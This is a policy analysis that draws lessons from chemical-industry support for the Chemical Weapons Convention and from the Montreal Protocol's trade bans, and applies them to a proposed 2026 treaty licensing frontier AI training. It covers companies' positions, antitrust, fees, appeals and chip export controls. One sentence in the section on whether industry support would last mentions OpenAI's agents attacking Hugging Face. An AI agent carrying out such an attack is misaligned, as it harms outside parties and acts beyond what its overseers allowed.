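By the 1980s, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, was advising US negotiators. Its members needed to repair their reputation, because Iraq had made mustard gas and nerve agents with ingredients and equipment from Western firms, and a leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989, Australia hosted officials from more than 60 countries and company representatives in Canberra, where the industry publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons.

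Governments also tested the draft rules at working plants. The United States held its first trial in early 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia, and more than a dozen countries reported on their own trials. Staff and officials acted out an inspection and noted which questions exposed commercial information and which records inspectors could use instead. Britain ran practice inspections at military sites too, and found that hosts could cover secret equipment and still satisfy inspectors. This finding helped persuade negotiators that managed access would work.

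The final rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention limit the burden on companies. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and stay no longer than 96 hours. For Schedule 3 plants, they give 120 hours' notice and stay no longer than 24 hours. The OPCW pays its inspectors, so the main burden on a company is its own staff's time.

The companies also stood to lose exports if their government did not join, because the convention bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties after three years. The association estimated the loss at up to $600 million a year, and its members used that figure in the Senate.

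### Drug makers and the biological protocol

Negotiations on the biological protocol began in 1995. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the American drug companies' association, became heavily involved only after governments had begun discussing visits to declared sites. It opposed routine visits and would accept only investigations of a specific suspicion.

Drug companies' secrets were harder to protect than chemical companies'. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a microbe that it has bred to produce a medicine, along with the temperature and nutrients that give the best yield. Unlike a chemical sample, a microbe reproduces, so an inspector who took a swab could grow as much of it as a competitor wanted. Visitors could also contaminate a sterile production line, and a mistaken report about weapons would hurt a company whose customers need to trust that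 its medicines are safe.

PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade group, doubted that visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would catch anyone. Chemical weapons programs normally need tonnes of material, whereas a biological program can start from a vial, and its staff can clean the equipment before inspectors arrive. The protocol also offered the companies little in return, since staying out would not have closed any export market to them. Yet the same companies routinely admitted inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because they could not sell medicines in the United States without its approval.

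### How much the companies decided

Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, told the other delegations in July 2001 that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving the ability to verify compliance. The drug industry's argument was therefore part of the official case. But the government also had its own reasons. Visits might have exposed secret American biodefense projects that the New York Times revealed that September, and the new administration disliked several other multilateral agreements. Drug companies in Europe and Japan raised similar objections to routine visits, but their governments continued to support the protocol.

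The Chemical Weapons Convention also had the support of the US government. George Bush presented an American draft in Geneva as vice president in 1984 and made the convention a priority when he became president. Industry support alone was not enough for ratification. In September 1996 the treaty's backers in the Senate postponed a vote they expected to lose, after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, opposed it. The Senate approved it the following April with 74 votes, and it would have failed if eight of those senators had switched. The industry's endorsement countered the complaint that the treaty would burden business and may well have decided that many votes, as may concessions such as the Senate's 28 conditions.

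On this evidence, industry can tip a close vote and improve a treaty's text, but a government's own wishes matter more. Both cases differ from 2026, when the largest AI developers are asking for some regulation and the US government rejects international control.

### What AI companies asked for in 2026

Supporting national rules, supporting an international agreement on the pace of development, and supporting licensing are separate commitments, but companies often don't distinguish between them in their statements.

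On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Fortune described the tools as a way to slow down if that ever became necessary, so a company could endorse the letter and still oppose every limit on development.

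Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, but the company is less supportive. ETV Bharat reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to "unchecked AI progress", and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook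 India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A treaty that limits training runs would restrict the research Musk expects to continue.

Amodei supports an international agreement, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. He could support a treaty that slowed development, but not the halt in the MIRI draft.

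OpenAI's clearest commitment is to national law. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, in The Business Times, reports that on 9 September the company called for mandatory rules tied to what models can do, and also said "compatible international standards will be necessary". Such standards could mean common tests without any common limit. OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared capability limits gave governments no role.

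Licensing has the least industry support. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's June proposal included an independent evaluator who could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's, eight days later, would let the government block or reverse one. In June, Amodei compared this approach to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position in September by asking Congress for evaluation gates before deployment.

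Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government would have to persuade a court to halt a model, was weaker than the company's June proposal. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. Amodei's November outline is stricter than the draft and would let regulators block unsafe models. It also calls for risk assessments before training, Common Dreams reported, but a developer that had done the assessment could start training without waiting for permission.

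### What frontier developers could gain

The main gain for companies is protection from less careful rivals. Suppose Larkfield, with its 20,000 chips, considers waiting 60 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. If the chips have no other work, the wait costs about $58 million at $2 an hour per chip. If a rival goes ahead meanwhile and takes customers worth $300 million, an invented figure, the total is about $358 million. A law that makes both companies wait would prevent the $300 million loss.

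OpenAI said on 30 November that shared standards should keep cautious companies from falling behind, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls by its usual name. In a September passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei wrote that regulation is the most effective way to pace development because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. A national law covers only companies under one government, so developers who worry about Chinese competitors have a reason to want a treaty.

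Companies would also gain legal protection. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a violation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The firm adds that existing protection, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, covers only part of what companies might agree to. A contributor to Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on permissible safety coordination before the 2026 debate.

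Amodei then asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies resisted, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. OpenAI thinks its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. It may be right about talks on safety methods. A 2014 policy statement by the US antitrust agencies treats sharing technical cyber threat data as unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies can make agreements about pace, capabilities or release dates, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would likewise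 protect information about threats, including loss of control over AI systems.

A licensing statute largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that each obey a legal limit have made no agreement. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the US Supreme Court also held that antitrust law does not stop competitors from jointly asking for legislation. Developers could therefore lobby together for the treaty and its statute even where an agreement among themselves would be risky.

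Companies could also gain from a single set of rules. Keith reported that Schruers, the trade group head who objects to differing state definitions, also argued that inconsistent rules could cost smaller businesses most. A treaty would extend the benefit of consistent rules abroad if every party accepted the same definitions, counting rules and declaration form, without adding forms of its own.

### What they could lose

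A delay costs developers money even when all of them wait, because customers who would have paid for the new model keep paying for the old one or buy nothing. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted some of this cost by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If Larkfield's chips stood idle for six weeks, the delay would cost about $40 million.

Trade secrets are likely to cause more resistance. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that neither has fully delivered it because both have intellectual property to hide. If developers restrict private evaluators they chose to admit, they will probably restrict a treaty's inspectors much more. As with the drug makers' microbes, a thief who copies model parameters has the whole product. Negotiators should therefore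 let companies comment on the table of who receives what before settling it.

### Chip makers, cloud providers, open-weight developers and small firms

Nvidia and other chip makers don't train most of the models at issue, but chip registers and transfer notices would affect all their large sales. They might accept this in exchange for a bigger market. If China declared its chips and admitted inspectors, Washington would have less reason to restrict sales there. But relaxing the export controls could lose the treaty Amodei's support, because he wants to keep them. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes him and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI.

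Cloud providers would have to report on their customers, some of whom compete with them. Google and Microsoft, for example, both rent out computing capacity and train their own models. An AI developer would not want a competitor to prepare its declaration, so the provider should report only the chips and hours used and the customer's license number. The customer should send its code and training plan directly to the national authority. A provider that checked the license and reported accurately should not be liable if the customer lied.

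Developers of open-weight models gain least from common rules and could lose their whole way of distributing models. OpenAI says a national framework should not restrict open-weight models, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Anthropic, which did not sign an industry letter supporting open weights, replied that it had never advocated banning them, Willison noted. Neither statement addresses the problem that an open-weight model cannot meet a license condition against copying.

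One possible concession is to let a developer publish any model that testers find no more capable than one already available for download. The developer would lose only the right to publish more capable models. But if a company in a state outside the treaty released a stronger model for download, the permitted level would rise for everyone, so the authority would need the power to suspend the rule.

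Small firms worry about fixed costs and queues. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July, reserves its strictest duty for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could shut out newcomers as effectively as a ban. Its example is a market with three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait. For Larkfield, nine months of idle chips would cost about $260 million, far more than any plausible license fee. A large incumbent could use its chips to serve customers while it waited.

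### Whether the support would last

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Whether or not he is right about companies' motives, those motives matter to treaty drafters because they affect when companies would withdraw their support. Companies that want licensing to keep rivals out would turn against a treaty that set low fees for newcomers, or against an authority that refused one of their own applications. Companies that fear losing control of their models would accept both.

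The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's six-week delay costs it money and keeps no competitor out. OpenAI changed its position within two months of its agents' attack on Hugging Face and now backs California bills it had previously declined to support, but a position that changed so quickly could change back. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would bring investors who expect revenue to grow. Anthropic also does not represent the whole industry. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals met "a chilly reception" elsewhere.

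The chemical companies kept supporting the chemical weapons treaty through more than a decade of negotiation, three presidents and a failed attempt at a vote. They stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, which gave them a reason to persist after public attention had moved on. Drafters of an AI treaty should likewise write the AI companies' gains into the text, so that nobody can drop the licensing requirement and keep the legal certainty and common rules.

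### Concessions to offer

**Trial inspections** should begin before governments settle the treaty's text. A first round could use a volunteer's data center and inspectors from its own country, and a second could add foreign inspectors. Afterward, the inspectors would list everything they had learned about the company that they did not need to judge compliance. Negotiators could then narrow access where the list was long. The companies' existing work with embedded evaluators could supply a first version of the list. The trials would also show how long it takes to check a declared training run, which no government can yet tell its developers.

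Fees should rise with the size of the run. Renting enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost Larkfield about $112 million at half speed, and a run of 10²⁵ about $11 million. A review by four people over eight weeks, at $5,000 each per week, would cost $160,000. As a flat fee, that would add 0.14 percent to the cost of the larger run and 1.4 percent to the smaller one. A fee of half a percent of the rental value would raise about $560,000 from the larger run and $56,000 from the smaller, so the surplus from one large application would cover the shortfall on nearly four small ones.

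If the authority chooses the auditors, it can pay them from the fees. Anthropic's June framework also proposed a system that assigns evaluators to companies, The Decoder reported. Anthropic currently chooses its own evaluators, and The American Conservative claims that the company hired the consulting firm Accenture for $1 billion over five years.

An AI authority that charges fees can commit to **deadlines** in return. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (1992), American drug companies pay the FDA to hire reviewers, and the agency commits to target dates for its decisions. Approvals became much faster, and the industry has supported every renewal. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later. An AI authority should therefore be able to extend a review once if it gives written reasons.

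The treaty can safely exempt some developers from fees, paperwork and company-wide duties, but exempting them from the prohibition would be dangerous. For example, a university could file a one-page declaration for a training run just above the monitoring threshold. Each exemption should expire after two years unless the parties renew it, because better training methods will make the exempt runs more powerful.

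**Appeals** protect a company against mistakes and against officials who favor its competitors. The FRONTIER Act provides for administrative review of emergency restrictions but limits what courts can do about provisional ones. A treaty could require every party to offer at least this:

"The national authority shall decide each application within 60 days of receiving a complete file, and may extend that period once by 30 days. It shall give written reasons for any refusal. An applicant may appeal to an independent tribunal, which shall rule within 60 days and sit in private where trade secrets require it. No training run may begin while an application or appeal is pending."

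Developers would fight the last sentence hardest. Without it, a company could finish the run before the tribunal ruled, since Larkfield needs under 12 days for 10²⁵ FLOP.

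## Using trade restrictions to bring in non-parties

Deadlines and appeals may persuade a developer to accept licensing, but they can't stop it from moving to a state that requires no license. Suppose Arden refuses Larkfield's application, and Larkfield's foreign investors then start a new company in Velmar, an invented state. Velmar is a non-party, meaning that it has not joined the treaty, so it breaks no obligation by letting the company operate. The new company hires engineers, buys 20,000 H100s and trains the model there. Arden can prosecute its own citizens who take part, and any company that Larkfield controls, but not the new company or its foreign staff.

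Velmar gets the investment by staying outside the treaty, while every country shares the risk. The treaty's members can give Velmar a reason to join by refusing to trade with non-parties in something Velmar needs.

### How a trade limit changes the choice

The economist Scott Barrett has analyzed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, in this way. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) treats joining a treaty as a game in which each state's best choice depends on how many others have joined. The example below simplifies that game and uses invented numbers.

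Ten identical states each decide whether to join a treaty that restricts their AI developers. A state that joins gives up profits worth 3 and produces a safety benefit worth 1 to each of the ten states, including itself, so joining leaves it 2 worse off before counting trade. Trade with each of the other nine states is worth 1. Under the trade restriction, members and non-members stop trading with each other. The table shows one state's total gain.

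| Other states that have joined | Join, no trade limit | Stay out, no trade limit | Join, trade limit | Stay out, trade limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| 9 | 19 | 21 | 19 | 12 |

Without the trade limit, staying out always pays 2 more. All ten states stay out and get 12 each, although they would get 19 each if they all joined. With the limit, joining pays as soon as six others have joined. For *N* states, a net cost of joining *c* and trade worth *g* with each partner, joining pays when the number of other members exceeds

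(*N* − 1)/2 + *c*/(2*g*)

which is 5.5 here. Barrett and Dannenberg call this level the tipping point. Below it, the trade limit hurts members more than outsiders, so the first few states to join would lose heavily if the others did not follow. For this reason they describe linking trade to another goal as risky even at best.

The treaty can reduce the risk by taking effect only after enough states have joined to pass the tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory. In some groups a single player could impose the link to trade, and in others the link required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups that needed a majority adopted the link less often, but they cooperated more reliably when they did and earned more overall. The experiment supports the design, but it does not predict how any negotiation would go, because governments have alliances and grudges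 that laboratory players lack.

The other danger is that non-parties retaliate. William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders, and assumed that every country would first agree not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that any country would keep such a promise. The table assumes that both sides lose the trade.

### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

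The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the Montreal Protocol's entry into force. The export rules were weaker. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export to non-parties, while other parties could but had to count those exports toward their own consumption limits. UNEP's current text shows that later amendments extended the export ban to all parties and both bans to more chemicals.

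| Chemicals | Import ban begins | Export ban begins |
|---|---|---|
| The main CFCs and halons | 1 January 1990 | 1 January 1993 |
| Other CFCs and two solvents | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HCFCs, used as substitutes for CFCs | 1 January 2004 | 1 January 2004 |
| HFCs, which warm the climate | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 |

The article also covers goods. Parties drew up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and banned imports of them from non-parties. In 1993 they concluded that they could not also ban products made with CFCs but not containing any. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether a factory used them to clean a circuit board. It would be similarly hard to enforce an AI treaty's ban on software or designs that a company had made with a banned model.

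Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making the chemicals, and may not offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for such exports. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives is exempt.

Two further paragraphs would be useful in an AI treaty. Paragraph 8 lets the parties permit trade with a non-party if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data showing this. Paragraph 9 treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so a state cannot join the original treaty, reject a later tightening and keep all its trade. A rule like paragraph 9 would be almost essential for a treaty whose training limits have to fall repeatedly.

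### Transfers under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets stricter trade limits for more dangerous chemicals. Parties may never transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, to a non-party. A ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties took effect in April 2000. Parties may still sell non-parties Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, if the buyer's government certifies that nobody will use them for weapons or resell them, and names the end users. The convention required the parties to consider stricter rules for Schedule 3 after five years, but they have not agreed on a ban.

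The threat of lost exports gave the American chemical industry a reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Israel, Egypt and North Korea were still outside it in 2025, 25 years after its ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties began. Their security reasons for staying out outweigh the loss of some chemical trade, and governments might also put security ahead of trade when deciding whether to join a treaty on frontier AI.

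### What brought states into the Montreal Protocol

Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports Barrett's explanation that each new member shrank the market open to non-parties, until staying out no longer made sense. The best statistical evidence comes from a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which Barrett and Dannenberg cite. It found that some countries' early adoption caused others to follow because of the trade restriction.

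*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other reasons for the Montreal Protocol's success. Scientists agreed on the cause of the damage, people could easily understand its link to skin cancer, and industry had reasonable substitutes for CFCs. Most countries expected to gain more than they spent, and some influential ones would have gained even by acting alone. The paper describes the trade bans as helpful because they prevented industries from moving to non-parties while keeping access to their old markets.

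Money also mattered. China and India, the two largest developing countries, refused to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, partly because of the cost of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, with $160 million for three years and up to $80 million more if further countries joined. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Both also faced the trade limits, so we cannot tell from their decisions which incentive mattered more.

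The trade limits probably sped up accession and kept industry from relocating, but the treaty might have succeeded more slowly without them. An AI treaty would lack some of that treaty's other advantages. Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, and a state that gives them up has no cheap substitute with the same abilities. An AI treaty would therefore have to rely more on trade limits, and a fund would probably have to offer something more valuable than money. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

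### What an AI treaty could withhold

Restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment is the strongest way to press non-parties to join. Article VI of the MIRI draft sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, need the Executive Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many. A state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

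Trade restrictions can put pressure on non-parties because so few companies make the essential parts of AI hardware. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for specialized memory. However, the draft goes further than it needs to by also requiring authorization to export advanced non-AI chips to non-parties, which could include the processors in phones and laptops.

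Cloud access lets a non-party's companies use chips that remain in a member state. The MIRI draft allows this because the secretariat can monitor those chips, though Scher and colleagues mention a ban as a possible further step. A ban would put more pressure on non-parties to join but add little safety, since a training run on rented chips already needs a license and a declaration in the host state. It could even reduce safety by encouraging the non-party to build its own data centers, which nobody could inspect.

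Restricting access to models is the least targeted option. Members could stop developers from selling AI services to customers in non-parties, another step that Scher and colleagues raise. This would immediately harm hospitals and small businesses there, while the developer that caused the problem might have its own models to rely on.

Countries can also restrict **market access**. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety rules, including testing before deployment and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to bring a shared agenda to the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

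Conditions on market access suit states that have many customers but few chips, and these states can apply them to American developers without waiting for the US government to act. A developer will comply if the market is worth more than compliance costs. Larkfield would accept a 60-day wait costing $58 million to keep customers worth $300 million a year, but not to keep customers worth $30 million a year. Like other rules triggered by release, these conditions would not cover models that a company uses only internally, so a licensing treaty would still be necessary.

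A first treaty should restrict exports of chips and tools and leave services alone unless that fails. It could combine the Montreal Protocol's exception with a minimum level of participation:

"One year after the States that Annex C lists as holding two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity have ratified, each Party shall prohibit exports of covered chips and chipmaking equipment to non-Parties. The Conference may exempt a non-Party if it admits inspectors and they find that it fully complies with Articles 2 to 6. A State that has rejected a lower threshold shall count as a non-Party under this Article."

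The Montreal Protocol used a similar test. To take effect, it needed at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled. The proposed ban could not start without the United States, because the country hosts most of the world's AI computing capacity.

### The reach and the leaks of current controls

The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, which gives some evidence of how a treaty's ban would work. Its controls also cover foreign-made chips based on American technology, including those made in Taiwan. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country.

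The controls had a large gap because Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to let it regulate such rentals, apparently because it thought the existing law was not enough. A treaty that restricts only "exports" could leave the same gap, so drafters who want to cover renting should mention it explicitly.

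BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 to try to close the gap. Exporters need a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company from a restricted country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The duty can also arise after delivery if the data center takes on such a customer. Centers that already serve these customers have 90 days to obtain a license. If a center will not disclose enough about its customers, the exporter must assume that they include companies that trigger the license requirement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

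*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Running at half their maximum speed, 750 chips would complete 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about 16 days. A rule strict enough to slow a competitor's largest projects could therefore miss training runs that a treaty bans.

The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers that report each month. Holland & Knight notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. BIS may take measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Earlier in November, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The timing alone does not prove that Malaysia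 acted because of American pressure, but if it did, chip controls can lead a host state to start something like a chip register.

US export controls on advanced AI chips serve American advantage and do not reward countries for joining a treaty. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as protecting sensitive technology that others could use to threaten US national security, and lists "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" among its objectives. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies the restricted countries as Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Cuba and Haiti. None of them could get off the list by licensing its AI developers. If the United States kept China on the list after it ratified a treaty, the controls would give China no reason to join.

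Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure technology supply chains, has a similar weakness. VOA (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed a declaration that included a promise to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both signed but became subject to the new license requirements within days, so membership did not guarantee them chips. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, are not among the signatories that VOA lists. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

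### Trade law and the security exception

The main agreement of the World Trade Organization generally forbids its members to ban exports or imports, or to treat one member worse than another. A separate agreement covers cloud and model services. Both allow measures that are necessary to protect human life and do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. Exempting non-parties that meet the treaty's requirements, as the Montreal Protocol does, is therefore fair and also helps parties defend their restrictions legally. If a non-party met every safety duty and parties still refused to sell it chips only because it had not signed, their ban would be hard to justify.

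The agreements also let a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, including in an emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each government judges this for itself. But in a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian transit trade, a WTO panel held that panels can check whether such an emergency exists. A state defending an AI chip ban would have to argue that dangerous AI development abroad is such an emergency, and no panel has ruled on this.

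A WTO ruling may have little practical effect. The organization's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can stall a ruling by appealing. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the controls have continued. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret past WTO rulings as more favorable to multilateral measures than to unilateral ones, and nobody has successfully challenged Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol there. Retaliation is the more immediate risk. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, and suspended them after a deal with Washington.

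### Smuggling, domestic chips and open models

Smuggling weakens a trade restriction more as a barrier to AI development than as an incentive to join the treaty. If Velmar has to pay smugglers twice the normal price for chips, joining still looks attractive. But if smugglers deliver one in twenty of the 20,000 H100s it planned to buy, those 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Members would therefore have to track chips after sale as well as block sales to Velmar.

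A domestic chip industry reduces a state's incentive to join. In the example with ten states, trade with each partner was worth 1. If home-made chips cut that value to 0.5, a state joins only after seven others have. At 0.2, it stays out even if all nine others have joined. The ban encourages such an industry by giving the non-party's chipmakers a protected market. The Straits Times reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy under license, while it tried to build its own industry. He thought China was probably many years behind. Bans on chipmaking tools slow such an industry more than bans on chips do, so members should restrict the tools first and longest.

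Open-weight models are the hardest goods to withhold. If members cut Velmar off from paid AI services, its businesses could switch to a downloaded model and its developers could fine-tune one. The November rule dropped an earlier American control on exporting the parameters of closed models. A treaty could restore that control for the most capable models, but the control would not affect models that developers had already published.

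### Poorer states

Trade restrictions on non-parties could punish states that pose no risk. Many would stay outside the treaty because their parliaments are slow and the subject seems remote, which is also why they lack chemical weapons laws. A university in such a country could then lose access to chips for weather forecasting or medical research.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption access to the fund and ten extra years to comply. An AI treaty could exempt shipments too small to form a registrable cluster, and let a state with no large cluster qualify for the exemption by filing a short declaration and accepting an occasional visit. Most poorer states would give up little by joining, because they have no frontier developer to restrict. Members could also pay for these states' licensing offices. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of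 enforcement*, warns that potent trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Both would suffer if the first country cut off from chip imports were a poor one with no AI industry.

### If the United States or China stays out

Assuming ten identical states also obscures the largest problem, which is that a state's decision can depend on one large trading partner. Suppose that one of a state's nine partners accounts for trade worth 5, and each of the other eight for 0.5. If the large partner stays out and all eight small ones join, the state gets 13 from joining and 16 from staying out, so it stays out too. If the large partner joins, joining becomes worthwhile for the state once two small partners have also joined.

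A coalition without the United States would lack the main chip designer, and its members would risk losing American chips. The Netherlands could restrict lithography machines and South Korea could restrict memory, but both countries depend on the United States for defense and would probably not use this leverage against it. Conditions on access to members' markets, as LaForge and Orr propose, are easier to apply because they target companies.

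If China did not join, the ban would add little to the controls China already faces, and Chinese chipmakers could eventually supply other non-parties. Countries that trade heavily with both China and the United States would have to choose between them, and the treaty could become another tool in the two powers' rivalry.

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other countries, with economic sanctions for those that needed a stronger push. The numbers in the example support this view. Trade limits can bring in a state like Velmar once the United States and China have joined, but they are unlikely to bring in either of those two.
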